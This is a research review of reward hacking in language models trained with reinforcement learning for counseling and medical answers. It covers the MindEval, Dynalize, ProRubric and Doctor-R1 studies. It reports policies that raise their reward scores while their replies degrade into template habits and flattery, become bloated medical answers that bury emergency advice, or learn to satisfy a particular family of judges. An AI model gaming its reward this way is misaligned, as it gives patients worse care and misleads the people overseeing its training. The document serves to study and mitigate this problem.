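Detecting this kind of hacking requires a measure that the policy is not trained on. Sword Health, a company that develops its own language models for mental health, built one called *MindEval* with four clinical psychologists (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025). A simulated patient with a detailed life story talks with the chatbot under test, and an LLM judge reads the whole conversation. The judge rates the chatbot from 1 to 6 on each of clinical accuracy, ethical conduct, understanding of the patient, the therapeutic relationship, and AI-specific communication quality, which covers faults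 typical of chatbots, such as wordiness and stock phrases.

All 12 models in the original study averaged below 4, with scores from 2.16 to 3.83. One psychologist who annotated conversations complained that the AI "kept patients in their comfort zone", a problem critics expect mood rewards to cause.

Four psychologists also rated 60 of the conversations, in which three chatbots each talked to the same patients. Pairs of psychologists agreed on which of two chatbots had done better with a given patient 53% to 76% of the time (chance would be 50%). The judge agreed with the average psychologist 67% of the time, about as often as the psychologists agreed with each other.

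MindEval deliberately leaves out imminent self-harm and other emergencies, so it can't measure the kind of failure that TherapyGym's safety flags cover. The psychologists also found the simulated patients too quick to open up and to accept suggestions.

### What happened when the score kept rising

The main experiment comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026), by a largely Sword Health team. They took Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which had already been trained further for clinical appropriateness, and trained it to write the next counselor reply in conversations from a private set of 10,000 samples from real people. The reward was the score from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to preferences derived from psychologists' annotations. On held-out pairs, the reward model predicted the preferred reply 78% of the time.

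The researchers trained the policy with a variant of GRPO for 200 updates, each using 16 replies to each of 32 conversations. They repeatedly ran the policy on MindEval, with another language model, GLM 5.2, as both patient and judge.

The reward model's score rose throughout training. The MindEval score peaked early at 3.69 and then fell, averaging 3.39 over the last quarter. That 0.30-point drop is nearly as large as the 0.33-point gap between Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the small open model Gemma 3 27B in the original MindEval study, although that study used a different patient and judge.

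| MindEval rating | Reward model only, best point | Reward model only, end | With penalties, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| Ethical conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| Understanding of the patient | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| Therapeutic relationship | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| AI-specific communication | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 |
| **Average** | **3.69** | **3.39** | **3.84** |

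All five ratings fell from the best point, but half of the total drop came from AI-specific communication. By this measure, the policy's clinical judgment worsened slightly, while its language became much more formulaic.

Baldo and colleagues had a language model look through the replies for habits that the reward model seemed to favor, and it described 20. The table lists six of them. The last column gives the counseling skill that each appears to exaggerate, which is this report's interpretation and not part of their study.

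| Habit | What the reply does | Skill it exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Insight attributed too early | Tells clients what they are "onto" before they have said so | Complex reflection |
| Long restatement | Spends three or more sentences repeating the client's message before a question | Reflection |
| Stacked questions | Asks two or more questions at once | Open questions |
| Filler opening | Starts with "Okay, so" or "Nice." | Acknowledgement |
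| Unrequested explanation | Explains at length how an exercise works | Psychoeducation |
| Option menu | Offers labeled paths and asks the client to choose | Collaboration |

By the end of training, more than 90% of replies to held-out conversations showed at least one of the 20 habits. The average was more than four per reply, nearly triple the average at the start of training. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

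None of these habits is necessarily a fault in a single reply, as Baldo and colleagues say about "Okay". Repetition makes them faults, because a counselor who restates, interprets and offers a menu in every message is following a template instead of listening. A reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect that repetition. The MITI's limit of one reflection and one question per reply would remove some of the incentive for these habits, but a reward based on its counts still wouldn't penalize them.

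One client said conversations with an old friend were no longer the same. The policy's reply opened with "Okay — so you're holding two things at once now" and ran to more than 150 words. It explained the client's feelings, reframed the problem, described her life back to her and asked what kind of connection would suit her. Another client said he had smiled when he met his wife after her dentist's appointment and they had ice cream. The policy responded by asking what his wife had been like on "that first date". DynaOpt's reflections contained similar misreadings.

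The same pattern appeared outside counseling. In a parallel experiment, Baldo and colleagues trained the same model to write short stories, using a reward model fitted to readers' preferences. By the end of training, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

### Penalties written during training

Their remedy, Dynalize, keeps the reward model and adds penalties while training is under way.

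1. Every five updates, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent replies, with their scores and labels showing which ones training is about to reinforce.
2. It looks for bad habits in the reinforced replies and describes each as a rule that a judge can check on one reply. A habit must appear in at least two different conversations.
3. A second check discards rules that duplicate existing ones, and at most one new rule joins the list each time.
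4. A smaller language model checks every new reply against the whole list.
5. A rule leaves the list when none of the sampled replies breaks it any more.

The reward then becomes:

r = r_RM − 0.5 × (number of rules the reply breaks)

Here r_RM is the reward model's score, and each broken rule subtracts 0.5 from the reward. Suppose a long reply scores 1.6 and breaks three rules, while a plain one scores 0.7 and breaks none. Without penalties, training favors the long reply by 0.9 points. With them, the long reply drops to 0.1 and training favors the plain one by 0.6. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% chance that a psychologist would choose the higher-scoring reply, so one broken rule cancels a 62% preference and four cancel an 88% preference.

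With Dynalize, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 over the last quarter of training, 0.45 above the run without penalties. The reward model's score ended slightly lower, at 0.92 compared with 1.00. The average reply showed fewer than two of the 20 habits. For the client with the old friend, the policy now wrote about 35 words and asked what was most missing from the conversations.

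The gain from the penalties is smaller when compared with early stopping. Keeping the best version from the run without penalties would have given a score of 3.69, and the penalties add 0.15 to 0.23 points over that. The score under Dynalize also fell after its peak, to 3.80 at the last step, so the penalties slowed the decline but did not stop it.

The penalties also take effect only after a habit has spread. "Okay" became as common under Dynalize as without it until a rule explicitly covered it. That rule applies to every filler opening, including the first harmless one in a conversation, because the judge cannot penalize repetition itself. One published reply from the penalized policy opens with "Got it." instead, which serves much the same purpose.

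### Who decides that a habit is a fault

The reward in this experiment came from psychologists' choices, but a language model determined which rewarded habits counted as faults. Some of these classifications are debatable. One rule penalizes prefacing an observation with a phrase like "tell me if this misses the mark", though many supervisors would want counselors to check an interpretation with the client. Five of the 20 rules penalize explaining why a technique works, but psychoeducation is among the 14 core CBT strategies that Zhou and colleagues list, and patients often need some explanation before they will try an exercise.

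These five rules also overlap so much that the duplicate check seems to have failed. If three of them were active together, one explanation could lower a reply's score by 1.5 points, enough to outweigh a preference of about 82%. Two of the five left the list within a few steps, so the full penalty of 2.5 points was probably rare.

Baldo and colleagues report no psychologists' ratings of either trained policy, so every judgment of the results comes from a language model. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and judged the MindEval conversations. Its instructions for finding bad habits gave inflated length, stacked questions and formulaic openings as typical examples, and MindEval's communication rating penalizes much the same faults. That rating improved the most of the five, but some of the improvement is therefore built into the method. The count of habits per reply also favors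 Dynalize, because the rules came from its own training run.

To check for bias in the judge, Baldo and colleagues had two other language models rate the same conversations. Dynalize led by 0.46 points with one and 0.64 with the other, so the result doesn't depend on GLM 5.2's ratings. It may still depend on a bias that language models share. Pombal notes in *Inside MindEval* that three LLM judges agreed more with one another than with the psychologists.

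Outsiders can't settle these questions because the conversations and the reward model are private. Client privacy is a good reason to withhold the conversations. But without the psychologists' choices, outsiders can't tell whether the psychologists favored long restatements and "Okay" or the reward model learned to favor them from accidental patterns in the data. The paper also gives no figure for how much the psychologists agreed with one another.

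Sword Health built the reward model, the remedy and the benchmark, and the two papers share three authors. Sword Health (2025) presented MindEval as a yardstick for its own development needs. This is a reason for some caution about the size of Dynalize's lead. It matters less for the evidence of hacking, because scores from a reward model and a benchmark built by the same company, both with psychologists' input, should be more likely than most to move together. MindEval's code, prompts and human ratings are public, so others can repeat that part of the evaluation.

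### Longer conversations and more data

Baldo and colleagues tried two other fixes. The first was to train on longer exchanges. When a policy is trained on one reply at a time, its input doesn't include its own earlier messages, so it can repeat an opening such as "Okay" without any record of having used it. In the longer exchanges, a simulated client answered and the policy replied up to four times. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the average score was the reward.

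The MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The reward model's input now included the repetition, but nothing suggests that its training data contained conversations in which a counselor repeated the same pattern every time, so it may never have learned to penalize it. Many of the habits were the same as before, including stacked questions and menus of options. Others were flattery, such as calling a client's idea "clever" or "perfect" when the client had only agreed to something minor. Mood rewards encourage such flattery, and it also appeared under this reward, which was built on clinicians' judgments.

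The second fix corrected the reward model itself. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs from the replies written during training and added them to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the preferred reply broke none of the rules and had scored well on the old reward model, while the rejected one broke at least one rule. The retrained model predicted psychologists' choices about as well as the old one (78.6% against 78.5%).

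Training a policy on it produced the same rise and fall on MindEval. Baldo and colleagues describe the new habits as mostly different from the first set, and conclude that a policy will find new weaknesses once developers repair the old ones. But about half of the 15 new rules closely match earlier ones, and stacked questions, restatement and menus of options all returned. The 15,000 pairs therefore seem to have weakened the reward for these habits without removing it.

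Some of the other habits were new. The policy had started closing conversations with a single word or fragment, such as "Night.", without acknowledging anything the client had shared, which was the opposite of the original problem. Replies that short break none of the original 20 rules, so the new pairs may have taught the reward model to favor them.

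## ProRubric and Doctor-R1: what happens when a checklist is summed

A developer who distrusts a learned reward model can write the standard as a checklist, have an LLM judge mark each item, and add up the points. TherapyGym does this with CTRS ratings. Even if every item is sensible, a sum lets a policy make up for one serious omission with several small successes. The clearest evidence comes from medical consultation, where *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a chatbot whose checklist score rose while its answers got worse, and proposes a remedy called ProRubric.

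### A higher score and worse answers

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions. Each question came with its own checklist of about 30 criteria, and an LLM judge decided which ones an answer met. The reward was:

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ (positive wᵢ), limited to between 0 and 1

Here sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight, which is negative for behavior to avoid. GRPO then compared eight answers to each question over 300 updates.

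The researchers tested the trained model on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, and gave it two scores. The coverage score uses detailed criteria written for each conversation, much like the training checklists. The appropriateness score uses criteria that clinicians wrote and that were not used in training. It measures whether the answer gets the main decision right for the person, for example by stating an emergency referral plainly.

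Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Two LLM judges comparing pairs of medical answers without a checklist also preferred the untrained model's answers, in 66% and 94% of the pairs they could decide. In a repeat of the training, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 updates.

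One test user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria, one of which was that the emergency referral not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

### Why the policy collects the easy items

A weighted sum gives each criterion a fixed number of points, however hard it is to meet. One training question came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and its 32 criteria were worth 233 points in total. Listing the urgent warning signs earned 10 points. Saying that the pain followed the accident, which the patient had just said, earned 8, and naming whiplash as a common injury earned 7. A policy with almost no clinical judgment can therefore earn 15 points by restating the question and naming a familiar injury, while one that gives only the warning signs earns 10.

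The researchers checked this incentive before any training. They edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases in ways that resemble what trained policies do, then scored them again.

| Edit to the answer | Change in summed reward (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Name a concrete checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
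| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 |

The paraphrases show that changes of about one point are noise, so deleting the key recommendation had practically no effect on the score. If the effects are additive, an answer that loses its key advice and gains one medical term would score about six points higher.

### Length, judge and KL penalty

The trained policy's answers were almost four times as long as the untrained model's, so length is an obvious possible explanation. The researchers tested it and several others while keeping the summed reward.

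| Version | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Summed criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Critical criteria weighted three times as heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 12,700 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Shorter answers were no more appropriate, but they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't show whether brief answers would have been better. The KL penalty, which keeps a policy close to its starting point, helped only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning. Extra weight on the critical criteria didn't help.

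The choice of judge affects the size of the fall but not its direction. A judge from a third model family ranked the models in nearly the same order. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the fall was much smaller, from 78.0 to 69.8. That judge passed answers on clinicians' criteria that the main judge failed 27.5% of the time before training and about 45% of the time afterwards. The policy had apparently also learned to satisfy judges from the training judge's family, a problem that summing alone doesn't explain.

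### Paying only for complete groups

ProRubric has a language model sort each checklist into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation. A group earns its points only if the answer complies with every criterion in it:

Sₖ = Π qᵢ (over the criteria in group k)

R = Σ WₖSₖ / Σ Wₖ

Here qᵢ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion i and 0 otherwise, and Wₖ is the total weight of the group. If four equal criteria together carry a quarter of the reward, meeting one adds about 0.06 in a plain sum. When they are grouped, meeting one adds, on average, 0.25 times the probability that the other three are met. That is 0.03 if the policy independently meets each of the others half the time, and 0.18 if it meets each 90% of the time. Grouping therefore reduces the reward for meeting one criterion in isolation and increases it for meeting the last criterion in a nearly complete group.

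The language model also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains. One such condition is presenting an emergency as non-urgent. The training judge then gives one verdict per group.

| How the criteria count | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Summed one by one | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Grouped, with the original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
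| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| All criteria in a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost by summing. In all the successful versions, no criterion earns credit on its own. Requiring every criterion to hold doesn't seem to explain the gain, since one overall score for the whole checklist did equally well. With the single group, all eight answers received the same reward in about two-thirds of the GRPO groups, which gives the policy nothing to learn from.

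ProRubric's answers remained far less appropriate than the untrained model's, partly because the groups are still summed. In the car-accident checklist, recognizing the emergency is worth 59 of the 233 points and discussing possible causes is worth 118. An answer that fails the emergency group and satisfies the other three still earns 75% of the reward. The generated failure clauses can also fail a group over a minor omission. The emergency group fails if the answer omits advice not to eat or drink, and the communication group fails without a closing summary, which encourages longer answers.

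Plain imitation did better on this test. The same small model, trained to copy answers that had scored best out of six on the checklists, reached 66.3 for appropriateness with about the same coverage as ProRubric. But it lost 5.7 points on medical exam questions, where ProRubric lost almost nothing.

### Missing criteria and weak judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had already reported the same reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where judges with a checklist preferred the trained model and judges without one preferred the original. They blamed checklists that omit important faults. The ProRubric experiments partly support this explanation. Adding one criterion to the summed list, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping the original criteria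 did. The ProRubric team gives this result less weight because the new criterion is almost the same as the clinicians' criteria. Still, the two explanations are compatible, and ProRubric with the extra criterion reached 43.1.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a problem that could undermine grouping. They examined 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that three stronger judges all rejected. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. A group of criteria that must all be met is also a criterion with several parts, so a weak judge could easily pass it when one part is missing.

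*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out a random part of the checklist at each training step, so a policy can't easily rely on one template. This might help prevent a fixed routine like the one TherapyGym's policy could learn. It wouldn't protect a decisive criterion, which would be left out as often as any other.

### The collapse did not appear everywhere

ProRubric also trained separate policies for science, writing and general chat, and scored all four domains on the same general criteria. With summed rewards, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in chat, and rose by 16.0 in writing.

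The type of checklist explains part of this pattern. Many medical criteria require only that an answer mention something, so naming an item raises the reward. Science questions had about eight criteria each, often steps in a derivation, and naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. The science policy gave less appropriate answers because it added correct material that nobody had asked for. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

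### Doctor-R1: empty empathy and a veto

*Doctor-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined a process reward with an outcome reward to train Qwen3-8B to question a simulated patient for up to ten turns and then make a diagnosis. The outcome reward scored the diagnosis. For the process reward, an LLM judge rated every turn from −5 to +5 on eight qualities, and the reward was their weighted average, scaled to between −1 and 1. The weights were 1 each for safety, reasoning and medical accuracy, 0.8 for information gathering, 0.7 each for completeness and agreement with a real doctor's reply, and 0.5 each for empathy and humility.

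Lai and colleagues read about 50 high-reward conversations a day during training. Early on, they found the policy repeating empathetic statements that gave the patient little information. They call these instances minor and give no rate. With the published weights, a perfect empathy rating adds only 0.08 to the reward, but GRPO responds to any difference between replies that are otherwise equal. The team adjusted the weights and penalties to address the repetition, and reports that later reviews found the problem under control.

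Their main defense is a veto:

- If the safety rating is below 0, the reward is −1.
- If safety is acceptable but reasoning or accuracy is below 0, the reward is −0.75.
- Otherwise, the reward is the weighted average.

In one case from their test set, a patient with a herniated disc had severe back pain that medication didn't relieve. The model suggested a specialist and asked about numbness and weakness, but not about bladder or bowel problems, which can signal an emergency. The judge rated the reply −3 for safety, 4 for accuracy, 3 for reasoning, and 1 or 2 for everything else. The weighted average would have given it a reward of about +0.30, but the veto gave it −1.

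A policy can offset TherapyGym's fixed deductions by earning more reward elsewhere, but it can't offset a veto. When Lai and colleagues trained without the veto, 1.8% of responses were unsafe, the same as without any process reward, compared with 0.8% for the full system. If these figures cover the 500 cases of their main test, the difference is nine unsafe responses versus four, which could be chance.

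A veto also magnifies the judge's mistakes, since one wrong safety rating gives a good reply the worst possible score. In a check on 40 cases, the judge's rankings correlated only weakly with physicians' (about 0.24). The veto also doesn't directly stop empty empathy, because a warm, uninformative reply can be safe, accurate and logical. Lai and colleagues have to rely on the other ratings to penalize such replies.

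### One counseling session, scored four ways

Two invented sessions show how compensation could work in counseling. Halfway through each, the man who wants to drink less says his daughter would be better off without him. In session A, the counselor replies that the man feels he has become a burden to her, then helps him plan his weeknight runs. In session B, the counselor asks directly whether he is thinking about suicide and whether he is safe tonight, which leaves little time for homework.

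A rater could give these CTRS scores, from 0 to 6 per skill:

| | Four general skills | Three skills for running the session | Four CBT skills | Total out of 66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: misses the danger | 4, 5, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 5 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 44 |
| B: asks about it | 5, 5, 4, 3 | 3, 3, 2 | 3, 4, 3, 3 | 38 |

The CTRS has no item for danger, so a plain sum favors A. Suppose the developer adds a twelfth item for responding to danger, on which A gets 0 and B gets 6. Suppose also that the grouped version puts this item with the general skills, weights each group by its number of items, and counts a group only if every rating in it is at least 3.

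| Reward rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the eleven skills | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Sum including the danger item | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Three groups, danger item among the general skills | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Veto for ignoring danger, otherwise the sum including the danger item | −1 | 0.61 |

Even with the new item, A makes up all six lost points through better homework, pacing and technique. Grouping puts B ahead, but if the rater gave B a 2 instead of a 3 for guided discovery, the whole CBT group would fail and B would drop to 0.42, below A. TherapyGym's clinicians agreed least on guided discovery. For counseling, it may be better to keep graded ratings for ordinary skills and reserve the veto for danger.

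The MITI has the same weakness. It has no item for danger, and the counselor's remark in session A would count as a complex reflection. Its relational score is an average, so a counselor with a 5 for Empathy and a 2 for Partnership still reaches "fair".

### How far the medical result carries over

The counseling rewards in TherapyGym and MIThinker combine separate scores of unequal difficulty, the same feature that caused trouble in medicine. A policy can therefore make up for a failure on a hard part with gains on easier ones.

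The scales are quite different, though. A medical checklist has about 30 narrow criteria, many of them satisfied by a mention, while the CTRS has eleven broad ratings of a whole session. That makes the CTRS more like the science checklists, where naming an item didn't earn credit. Likewise, in TherapyGym's own test, adding CBT vocabulary to its conversations didn't raise the judge's score. The medical experiment also used single answers to single questions, which encouraged the policy to cover all possibilities at once, whereas a counselor replies in a few sentences and can return to a subject later. The appropriateness scores in that experiment came from an LLM judge, although it agreed with physicians' ratings nearly as well as the average physician did.

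TherapyGym's run without a safety penalty is the closest evidence from counseling. Its reward left safety out entirely, so the run shows the effect of a missing criterion but doesn't test whether points from other criteria can make up for a failed one.

Edits like those *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* made before training would test this directly with little effort. A developer could take counseling transcripts in which the client discloses a danger, replace the counselor's response to it with a good reflection, add an agenda and a homework task, and see whether the reward rises. TherapyGym's edits added words to the therapist's replies but never removed the most important reply.
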